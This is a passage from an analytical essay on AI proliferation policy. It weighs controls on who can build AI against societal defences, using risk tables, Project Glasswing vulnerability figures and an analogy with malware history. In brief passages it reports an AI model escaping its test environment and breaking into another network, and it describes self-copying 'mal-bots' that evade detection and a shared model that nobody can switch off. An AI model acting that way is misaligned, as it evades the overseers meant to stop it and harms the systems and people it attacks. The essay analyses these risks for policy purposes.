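Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act alone. They could share their information, follow a majority vote, or act only when their own estimate of the action's value is well above zero. The safe margin grows with the number of agents. In one version of the model, it is 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two agents and 1 for four. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on guidelines. They knew who the other microbiologists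 were, but an amateur who fine-tunes models at home does not know how many others are considering the same thing, and a rogue developer would ignore a majority vote.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record is awkward for the argument. Much of what people now call progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, and most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues would presumably have voted against leaking the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this concession central to its criticism. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a bias towards acting alone. Both replies are plausible and hard to test. But few of these mavericks could have killed millions of people by being wrong, so their success is weak evidence about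 people whose mistakes could.

### One in 100,000

The formula also works for malice, with *p* as the chance that a given actor causes a catastrophe in a given year. Nobody has measured that chance, so the 1 in 100,000 used below is only an illustration.

| Number of actors | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
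| 100,000 | 63% | 99.995% |

If ten laboratories were building general-purpose AI, the risk of catastrophe would be low enough that a regulator could reasonably focus on other problems. If the number grew to 100,000 developers, each as trustworthy as those laboratories, a catastrophe within ten years would be almost certain. Each developer would then have to be a hundred times safer to bring the yearly risk down to 1%.

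The calculation wrongly assumes that the actors are independent. Most would be modifying the same few open-weight models and facing the same defences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that these models can't be used to cause a catastrophe, and a 10% chance that they can, in which case *p* is 1 in 10,000. The average *p* is still 1 in 100,000. Yet the yearly risk of at least one catastrophe from 100,000 actors falls from 63% to 10%, and it stays at about 10% over ten years, because more time doesn't change whether the models are dangerous. The expected number of catastrophes in a year is one in both versions, but in the correlated version they all occur in the bad case, where an average of ten actors would succeed in the first year. So the simple formula overstates the chance of any catastrophe and badly understates how many to expect if there is one.

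Imitation has a similar effect. Bostrom remarks that once somebody has carried out an attack, the idea is on everyone's mind, which would raise *p* for the next person. A police crackdown would lower *p*, but neither effect changes the chance of a first catastrophe.

The formula also gives every actor the same *p*, although a large laboratory has far stronger models than a hobbyist, and a hobbyist has nobody to check their work. Even so, the table shows why people who hold this view care so much about *N*. A government can inspect ten companies and perhaps improve their *p*, but it has no comparable way to do this for 100,000 strangers.

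### How governments could lose the option

If the number of capable actors matters this much, governments may want to stop it from growing. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to enforce an international agreement that bans training above a compute threshold, and rates how reversible each would be. Under the agreement, states would gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that makes training cheaper. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development.

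| | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hardware** | | States can't track existing chips; states can't track new production | Developers defeat the monitoring |
| **Training thresholds** | Algorithmic progress continues; new methods arrive, or models gain ability by running for longer | Decentralised training; research restrictions fail | |
| **Dangerous models** | Somebody develops one; somebody releases one; somebody releases an autonomous one | | |
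| **Politics** | | Society comes to depend on AI; the balance of power between states changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states don't punish violations |

The pathways reinforce one another. Hidden chips matter more as training needs less computing, and decentralised training makes them more useful. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that would now take one chip 7,900 years would take it one year after about eight years of progress at the slowest rate, or a little over two at the fastest. The range is enormous, and Davidson's point about small runs suggests that a single chip would benefit less than a large cluster. But nobody can withdraw a training method once it is widely known, so these reductions in computing will not be reversed.

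Barnett thinks restraint has to come before a dangerous model exists, because a government can find the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that training a frontier model may take. Running one takes only a single cluster of a few chips, so containing a dangerous model would mean monitoring very small installations everywhere.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem either. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. The weights of even the largest open models fit on a cheap drive, and the developer could keep a copy much more easily than an outsider could steal one. Even an honest developer couldn't prove to a rival state that no copy remained, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem.

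The ratings are Barnett's judgement, not measurements, and the definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model is very wide. It includes any model that somebody could modify to cause catastrophic harm, or to help substantially in building another model that would. Barnett still regards existing systems as safe enough to keep running, and notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power and that few researchers can advance the frontier. On Barnett's account, then, the window is still open. Because nobody can tell in advance when it will close, Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips and capabilities now.

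Anthropic's disclosure about the training compute of its 2026 models is directly relevant to whether many actors will be able to build general-purpose AI. backslashN points to a proposal called Plan A, which would let laboratories publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If unmonitored clusters are already large enough, publication would give the advances to the people the monitoring was meant to stop.

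### Small models

While Barnett is mainly concerned with models that don't exist yet, Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND looked at the harm that small existing models could do. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a modest score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated how much computing someone would need to repeat four kinds of harm with models of under 30 billion weights: fraudulent emails to a company's staff, fake nude images, voice-cloning scams and political bots.

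Puri based the campaigns on real cases. The bots, for instance, are modelled on a network of 13,000 accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum. He measured how much computing it takes to generate each text, image or sound on an Nvidia V100, an old data-centre chip. He then ran simulations that randomly varied the uncertain quantities, such as post length and model size, within set ranges. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be more than enough for each campaign, even at the upper estimate.

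A regulator might respond by lowering the compute threshold. To test this, Puri estimated how much computing five ordinary jobs need. Predicting the structures of 559 proteins takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations, and training a system that recommends advertisements takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹. He concludes that all five jobs need more computing than any of the harmful campaigns.

His own figures don't quite support that. At the low end of his assumptions, the bots write 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each with a model of two billion weights. At two operations per weight per token, that takes 10¹⁶ operations, while he estimates at most 10¹⁴ for a day of call-centre transcription. The uses still overlap enough that a regulator couldn't set a limit that stopped the bots without also stopping the protein research. The European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is more than ten million times what even the largest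 version of the bot campaign would use.

This is good evidence that thresholds miss small-scale abuse, but much weaker evidence for Bergal's scenario. None of the four campaigns would cause anything close to devastation as Bostrom defines it. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small could carry out the campaigns successfully, and that developers may have tuned models to do well on the tests. The models he measured came from companies such as Microsoft and Mistral, so he shows how cheaply outsiders can run capable models, but not that they can make them.

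### What a delay is worth

Defenders can still prevent disaster if they make good use of the time before a dangerous capability reaches outsiders, which Pilz and colleagues call the critical period. Bostrom allows that a black-ball technology might at first require special equipment and expertise, so that for several years only the staff of certain laboratories could use it. Governments could screen those people while building more durable protections. Supporters of open weights argue that wide access also helps defenders, since more researchers can examine the systems and find their flaws.

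The reply is that defence may not keep pace. Puri thinks it could be much easier to design and release a bioweapon with AI than to produce a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population, even for a government with far more computing power. Many companies also lack the staff or money to install defences that do exist. In 2020, Bergal similarly worried that the first AGI might be safe but still unable to protect the world from unsafe AGI built soon afterwards.

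The delay may also be shorter than a comparison of test scores suggests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced outsider could get it to do after further training. More people can modify such a model, and nobody supervises how they run it, so it can be dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed model.

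The defences also take time to put in place. For the worst Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective preventive policing would work, and he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that software monitors continuously. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He recognises that it would also be very useful to any despot. It would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. International agreement is even slower. After decades of effort, the nuclear powers have achieved only limited disarmament, although all of them accepted that the danger was real.

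Some experts doubt that anyone can contain these capabilities after they spread. One comment in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, calls containment at that point infeasible, though this isn't a finding of the survey. Malo Bourgon, who heads the institute where Barnett works, drew a narrower conclusion in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, recorded on openparliament.ca. Bourgon said that developers should publish every model that doesn't carry such risks, but that publishing ever more powerful ones indefinitely could make the world unstable.

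How much a delay helps therefore depends on the defence. Open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by about half a year. That may be long enough to find a flaw in hospital software and write a patch, but a hospital that takes a year to install the patch gets no protection from the delay.

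## The view that defences matter more than control of developers

People who put defence first argue that defences help regardless of who trained the model. Patching a hospital's software helps protect it as much from a model trained in secret by a gang as from one trained by a licensed laboratory. Proponents of this view mostly assume that AI will spread, and conclude that trying to control who makes it will fail, do harm, or both.

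### What licensing might do

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, asked what would happen if the licensing scheme of Anderljung and colleagues became law. Howard co-founded fast.ai, a group that teaches programmers to build AI. He thinks licensing will be a nuisance at worst if AI stops improving. He is mainly concerned with a case that also worries the scheme's supporters, in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history.

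Howard argues that nobody can guarantee the owner of a general-purpose model will never do harm with it, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the weights from nearly everyone and let the public use the model only through a narrow service, such as a chatbot. The company's own staff still have the whole model, which they can study, fine-tune and use to build the next one. As AI becomes more powerful, this difference matters more, and people will try harder to get full access. A rich company can pay for its own training run, which Howard put at about $100 million in 2023. A criminal can bribe an employee or steal the weights, and an ambitious politician can try to get control of the licensing board. Only the rich and the unscrupulous would then have the technology, and Howard expects such a large difference in power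 to end in violence or subjection. He therefore thinks licensing could make a catastrophe more likely.

The argument depends on the restrictions being weak enough for criminals to evade but strong enough to concentrate power. Both can be true for a while, because law-abiding people will comply even if criminals don't. But if weights are as easy to copy as Howard believes, the licensed companies' monopoly shouldn't last long. Howard also advised governments to wait, partly because of a forecast that gave transformative AGI less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. That forecast looks much less plausible now than it did in 2023.

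Howard wants the law to regulate how AI is used instead of requiring licences. Anyone who does harm with a model would be liable for it, and anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and sometimes pass an audit first. He thinks securing every laboratory machine that can print dangerous DNA would be far less invasive than policing every computer.

### Resilience

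The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but through institutions that had time to react.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with the limits of making the model safe. Suppose an attacker wants to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The attacker searches social media for employees, picks some targets, writes each a personal message and logs in with whatever passwords come back. The model receives a request for a persuasive email, with no sign of whether it is for marketing or fraud, because only the attacker's own program connects the steps. The developer must either make the model refuse, which takes a tool away from honest marketers, or let it write the attacker's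 email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences have to be downstream of the model, in mail filters, browsers and operating systems.

They then criticise nonproliferation, their word for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as licences, export controls and bans on open weights. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing law, and inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets cheaper. Such policies also make society more fragile. If thousands of products rely on the same few models, one flaw affects them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If the weights leak anyway, a country that has relied on secrecy has no other defence.

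Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage. They sort the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions such as the free press, and the second builds up research and expertise in government. The third is specific defences that help however AI develops, including early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. A supporter of licensing could accept all three. The dispute is over the fourth group, which includes publishing open models and making AI widely available to defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and recommend them "cautiously". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already argued, more mildly, that adaptation complements limits on what models can do.

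The two returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but inspectors could at least look for enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. A government that wanted to delay the spread of such models by more than a few months would have to keep adding controls, eventually over what people may publish. The American government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of these restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

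Kapoor and Narayanan regard export controls on chips as a modest step, and think that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also concede that the American government has done little to build resilience. A president can restrict a handful of AI companies by decree, but protecting thousands of schools and water companies takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. They present this difficulty as a reason to improve ordinary government, though it is also a reason to doubt that the defences will be ready.

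### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, examines what a delay could achieve. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause mass deaths and that some of them will try. But she argues that a policy aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at the time, differs from one aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Frontier systems stay expensive, so a government can keep track of them. Terrorism is a problem of fixed capability, and any fixed capability costs less every year.

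Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year. At first inspectors watch a few enrichment plants. In the end they have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a clear forecast that AI will gain a dangerous capability and the point at which almost anyone can have it. The critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe starts only when somebody discovers the capability in a model, so a good forecast gives defenders extra time. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices make known pathogens. Companies can lengthen the buffer by testing for such capabilities early and by keeping new models private for months or years. She therefore supports limited nonproliferation, which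 Howard would presumably resist.

Toner doesn't promise that this will work. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval.

### Where the defences act

To break into a computer, an intruder usually needs a flaw in its software, a program that takes advantage of the flaw (an exploit) and a machine on which the flaw hasn't been repaired. The software maker's repair, called a patch, stops break-ins such as ransomware attacks on hospitals by fixing the flaw on each machine where it is installed, so it works even if the attacker already has the exploit. A patch doesn't protect a hospital that hasn't installed it or stop someone who logs in with a stolen password, though requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, helps with the latter.

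Screening DNA orders is a defence against home-made pathogens. Somebody who wants to make a virus needs a design, the genetic material, equipment and a lot of practical skill. Many people order DNA from manufacturers, which can compare the sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. The screening happens after any AI help with the design but before a virus exists. It fails if the buyer finds a careless supplier or owns a machine that prints DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan also propose tracking dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to try to get around the checks.

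Fraud controls can stop a scam as late as the payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. A bank can hold a suspicious transfer without knowing whether the caller was a person or a cloned voice. But such controls protect only money that passes through a bank, and can't help the victim of a faked nude image.

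Early access to a strong model has to come before an attack begins, so that defenders can use it to find flaws while attackers still have weaker models. This works only if a developer has the better model first and keeps it from the public for a time. The defence therefore depends on some control over at least that developer's model, even if the control is voluntary.

### What defenders did with a head start

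Anthropic ran something close to a test of early access in 2026. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company wouldn't release it generally. Anthropic reported that by May 22 it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in a previous version.

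Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches "weird" and objected that outsiders had to take the company's data on trust.

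The head start lasted a little under five months. In mid-August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model so good at hacking that the company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Writing one of those patches took about two weeks, so the delay left no time to install it. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview.

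Other comparisons show similar gaps. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, an American government testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, hacked about as well as a Claude model from February, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, matches June's Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

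Few of the findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which covers open-source software, were marked as fixed by the time GLM-5.3 was public. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 26,153 findings on September 8, with 202 marked as fixed. By November 2 it listed 37,966, with 217 marked as fixed.

These numbers make the result look worse than it was. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed by November, whether or not they had answered the report. Most of the 37,966 findings were still unchecked, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those reported. The ledger also leaves out what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products. The partners are probably responsible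 for most of the benefit, since the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Nobody outside the partners knows how many of those flaws they have fixed.

So in some places defenders did fix flaws before attackers could use them. Firefox was much safer by the summer, and other products whose makers could repair their own code presumably were too. But volunteers got a long list of reported problems and little time to fix them, and some of the problems weren't real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

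VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would also produce a low number, because attackers can't use flaws that are patched in time. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to favour its own interpretation.

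Lambert, who has long argued for open models, wrote in early October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he saw little public evidence of new harm. A rush of critical flaws in software such as PHP, which runs much of the web, followed in what people called Black October. Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He still expects an expensive period of repair rather than a collapse, and points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from a Firefox user's computer, but an attacker would still have to get people to visit it. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects AI to uncover many more flaws that several organisations must repair together, which takes longer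 than fixing one company's product.

This is consistent with Kapoor and Narayanan's view. They argue that automated tools have found flaws at superhuman scale for years and have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them more thoroughly. They concede that 15-year-olds could take down large shopping sites in the early days of the internet, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now. They propose paying for the same testing in those places. The Glasswing figures suggest that repairs would need funding as well, because finding flaws is no longer the slow part.

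Defending against pathogens is harder because, as Puri points out, vaccines take so long to produce and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that attackers also face slow steps, such as obtaining materials and learning laboratory skills that written instructions don't convey. Toner proposes stockpiling protective equipment and developing drugs that work against many viruses, so that the response needn't wait for a new vaccine. These are good reasons to expect fewer successful attacks, but they are less reassuring if a single success could kill millions of people.

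### Openness as a defence

More than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter dated July 24 and posted in August. The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that prohibition would still be a mistake, because defenders need models as strong as the attackers' and a wider community can find and repair more faults. They add that a breach or failure of one model does more damage if only a few closed models exist. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing.

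Most of the signatories would profit from this. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent them out. Hugging Face hosts the models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build on them. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed too. OpenAI is a less obvious signatory because it mainly sells access to closed models. Anthropic, whose business also depends on closed models, didn't sign. These commercial interests don't show that the signatories are wrong, and the security argument in the letter is much the same as Howard's. But the signatories offer no evidence on how often open models have helped defenders more than attackers.

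A more radical proposal would share the training itself. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes a network in which thousands of strangers contribute computing power and receive part-ownership of the resulting model. The model would stay split across their machines, and nobody could extract a complete copy. Long works for Pluralis Research, which is developing this kind of training.

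Long argues that this would lower the overall risk. Everyone could see the training data and the design, so a hidden fault would be harder to plant. No single company would own the model, and the pressure to race would ease because cooperation would produce better models than competition. A malicious participant couldn't strip out the safeguards, since changes would need the others' agreement. This last benefit depends on nobody being able to extract the weights, and Long leaves the technical details of preventing that to later work.

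He also expected payment to attract far more computing than any company owns. Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times as much power as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. By the end of 2025, however, OpenAI alone was using about 2 gigawatts, so the miners' 2022 figure was only eight or nine times that of one company. The miners' specialised machines also can't train AI models.

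Long calls the main danger of his scheme the No-Off Problem. The scheme would reduce the power of any one owner by removing the person whom a regulator could order to stop. A company can switch off its servers, but a shared model keeps running as long as enough participants stay connected. Participants lose income if they leave, and if the model is valuable, newcomers will replace those who quit. A government could try to sabotage training by joining the network and contributing bad results, but this would work less well as the network got better at checking contributions. Long thinks the only remaining option might then be to disrupt physical communication lines.

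### Harm without a misuser

The No-Off Problem matters most if the system itself is dangerous. Most of the arguments for defence assume a human attacker. Howard goes furthest, arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do no harm until someone uses them. But in July 2026 an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's network, according to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026). Howard could count testing as use, but then his distinction between development and use would no longer exempt developers from regulation, since every developer tests its models.

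Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended and causes a disaster, a speculative risk. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurement settled which. They think research may likewise show that the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. They also expect organisations to try a system on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones, so that one which takes orders too literally would fail early. They regard a system that behaves well only until it has enough power as an engineering problem, which better AI will help to detect.

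This reply is weakest for amateur developers. A bank may well test an agent for a year before letting it move money. The three graduate students who leave theirs running over the holidays with no spending limit have done no such testing, and no institution checks the agent before it acts on the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor can still point to the defences of the systems it might attack, because a patched network keeps out AI intruders as well as human ones. Those defences should work against an agent about as capable as defenders have prepared for, but they give much less protection against one that is better at finding flaws than anything the defenders have.

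Toner excludes machines more capable than people from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of criminals using new tools but none of such machines, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would be enough to deal with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to be ready to change course if AI turns out not to be a normal technology. Most of their programme is easy enough to reverse, since a government can stop funding a screening scheme or rewrite a rule, but it can't take back the weights of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

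## How far making AI resembles making malware

Nobody needs a licence to write software, and some people have been writing viruses for about forty years, yet computers have remained useful. People who fear rogue AI developers see the viruses as a sign of what to expect, while people who put defence first are reassured that computers still work. The strength of both arguments depends on how closely making AI resembles making malware.

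### The analogy and its authors

Yampolskiy writes that ordinary software already controls stock trading, nuclear power plants and traffic lights, so one serious design flaw could harm millions of people. He considers viruses, spyware and other "Hazardous Software" worse because their creators mean harm. Giving such a program the abilities of a truly intelligent system would create what he calls "Hazardous Intelligent Software", which he expects to pose risks that no existing malware does.

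Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, predict that people will make hostile AI on purpose, as they already make computer viruses. They list eleven kinds of possible makers: armed forces, governments, corporations seeking a monopoly, villains who want to rule the world, malicious hackers, doomsday cults, depressed people who want to die by AI, psychopaths who want fame, criminals who want a machine to take the legal risk, people who deny that AI is dangerous and so ignore precautions, and unethical safety researchers who need a problem to justify their funding.

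Armed forces, governments, hackers and criminals already write malware, so the comparison supports including them on a list of malicious AI makers. It gives much less support for including the doomsday cult, because most malware writers want to steal, spy or gain an advantage, and they need a working world to benefit from that. People who deny the danger don't really belong on the list, because they would do harm through carelessness.

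Yampolskiy argues that creating malevolent AI should be a crime, but he recognises that somebody would have to distinguish such AI from a slightly more effective weapon. Governments are on his list of likely makers, and they would write the definition, so they would presumably exempt themselves. He adds that a system built to enforce one society's laws faithfully may look malevolent to another.

Samuel Hammond made a more modest version of the analogy in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023). He imagines "mal-bots", harmful agents that fall short of superintelligence and are small enough to run on a home computer without the owner noticing. He thinks people will inevitably use them, as they use any other malware. In his example, a rejected man gives a mal-bot his former girlfriend's photographs and details of her fears and food allergies, and tells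 it to torment her, avoid detection and copy itself. It phones her with threats, sends her food she is allergic to and applies for credit cards in her name. The man eventually regrets this but can't stop it, because copies are running on thousands of strangers' computers, and the woman then downloads a mal-bot of her own.

Hammond says a small minority of such users would be enough to spoil the internet for everyone. He cites ChaosGPT, an agent somebody built soon after GPT models became widely available. It is good evidence that people will try such things, but it doesn't show that they will succeed.

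Neither version sets out its steps. The argument seems to be:

1. Some people write harmful software on purpose, for money, power, revenge or amusement, even where the law forbids it.
2. Harmful general-purpose AI would serve some of the same purposes at least as well.
3. Some of these people will have the means to make it.
4. Police and regulators will not stop all of them in time.
5. Therefore, somebody will make harmful general-purpose AI on purpose.

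People write malware on purpose, and they could plausibly have similar motives for making harmful AI, as long as "harmful" means something like a better tool for extortion. A ransomware gang needs victims who can pay, so it has no use for a system that might end civilisation. The analogy therefore supports a conclusion well short of catastrophe, and an argument that such AI would be catastrophic needs a further premise about what the AI could do.

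The claim about means is the most contested, because people who expect a few large laboratories to stay ahead disagree about it with people who expect there to be many developers. The history of malware can't settle the disagreement, since writing a virus never required a data centre, but it can show how people behave once they have the means.

### From the Morris worm to crimeware

Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell University, released one of the first internet worms in 1988. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, whereas a virus attaches itself to other software. Morris's worm broke into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, using trusted connections between computers, and guessing passwords.

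Morris didn't want the worm to overload the computers it reached, so it checked whether a copy was already present. A defender could have faked a positive answer, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would arrive. A computer that received 70 visits could end up with about ten extra copies, and thousands of machines became unusable. Cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 a site. Morris was skilled, and he released the worm from another university to hide its origin, but the damage came from misjudging one number. An AI developer who releases an agent with a badly chosen limit could make a similar mistake.

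Four years later, people no longer needed Morris's skill to make malware. In July 1992 a hacker known as Nowhere Man released the Virus Creation Laboratory, a program that let people with little or no programming experience make viruses. Many of its viruses did nothing, often because their code was faulty, and antivirus programs easily caught many of the others, but several still became widespread.

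By 2001 the toolkits were better. That February Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, downloaded the Vbs Worm Generator, written by an 18-year-old in Argentina, and used it to make a worm within a few hours. The worm arrived by email, disguised as a photograph of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. If somebody opened the attachment in Microsoft Outlook, the worm sent itself to everyone in their address book. Reports at the time ranged from hundreds of thousands to millions of infected computers. The worm didn't damage files, but it produced so much email that some companies shut down their mail systems.

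De Wit gave himself up three days after releasing it. A court sentenced him to 150 hours of community service and confiscated his collection of viruses. The mayor of his town said he was willing to interview him for a job. The Argentine took the toolkit off his website and considered himself an involuntary accomplice.

Money then became a more important motive. The word "crimeware", for malware that automates theft and fraud, dates from 2005, and online markets emerged where criminals could buy tools instead of writing them. One product, Blackshades, let its users secretly control other people's computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2023) cites the case of Blackshades' Swedish co-creator, who sold malware to thousands of people in more than 100 countries and received a 57-month sentence.

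So a few skilled people came to make the tools, and many unskilled people used them. Programmers call the unskilled users script kiddies. They can do a lot of damage but often know too little to cover their tracks. Some have accidentally sent Microsoft their own malware because it crashed while they were working on it and they agreed to report the crash.

Open-weight AI has a similar division of labour. A few companies pretrain the models, a larger number of enthusiasts remove refusals or package agents, and anyone can download the results. Pistono and Yampolskiy foresaw something like this. They worried that wide distribution of AI source code would let people without much technical skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and admitted that they didn't know how to prevent it.

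The problem is easier with AI than with malware in one respect, because the most important toolmakers are identifiable companies. A government with jurisdiction over Moonshot or Meta can regulate them, but governments had no way to regulate Nowhere Man. AI also makes the problem harder. An old malware toolkit could only produce variations on what its author had written, which helped antivirus companies recognise the results. A general-purpose model can help its user repair code that doesn't run and rewrite code that a scanner has caught. An unskilled person with a good model therefore depends less on the toolmaker than de Wit did, and may also make fewer of the mistakes that gave script kiddies away.

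### A comparison by property

| Property | Malware | General-purpose AI | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An ordinary computer, time and sometimes a purchased exploit | Tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model; a few rented chips to fine-tune one; an ordinary computer to build an agent | Yes for agents and most fine-tuning, no for frontier training |
| Skill | High for making a new tool, low for using it | High for pretraining, moderate for fine-tuning, low for using the result | Mostly |
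| Cost of copying | Almost nothing, and worms copy themselves | Little to copy the weights, but a lot to run the largest models | Only for small models |
| Legitimate uses | Few, mainly security testing | Most uses | No |
| Detectability | Scanners can find it on victims' computers | Large training runs are conspicuous, but a modified model on a private computer isn't | Only for agents that run on victims' computers |
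| Speed of repair | Days to months for a patch, and longer before everyone installs it | Similar for hacking, but possibly years for a pathogen | Only for hacking |
| Worst-case damage | Billions of dollars, and disruption of essential services | Unknown, possibly mass deaths | No, if the worst fears are right |

Model size matters so much to Hammond's scenario because larger models are harder to copy and run. The Kournikova worm was a short script that fitted easily into an email. The weights of Kimi K3 would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second and need a rack of expensive chips to run, so an agent based on a model like that can't spread through home computers. A four-gigabyte model would download in a little over five minutes at the same speed, and many home computers could run it. Hammond was right that small models would become capable, but a mal-bot that relies on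 them will always be weaker than the best systems of its time, including those that defenders use.

Such a mal-bot would also be fairly easy to find. Antivirus software works largely by comparing files with known malicious code and watching for suspicious behaviour. A hidden program that takes up several gigabytes and keeps the processor busy is more conspicuous than a short script. Hammond assumes that its makers could package it to avoid detection. This may work on some computers, but defenders would still get copies to study.

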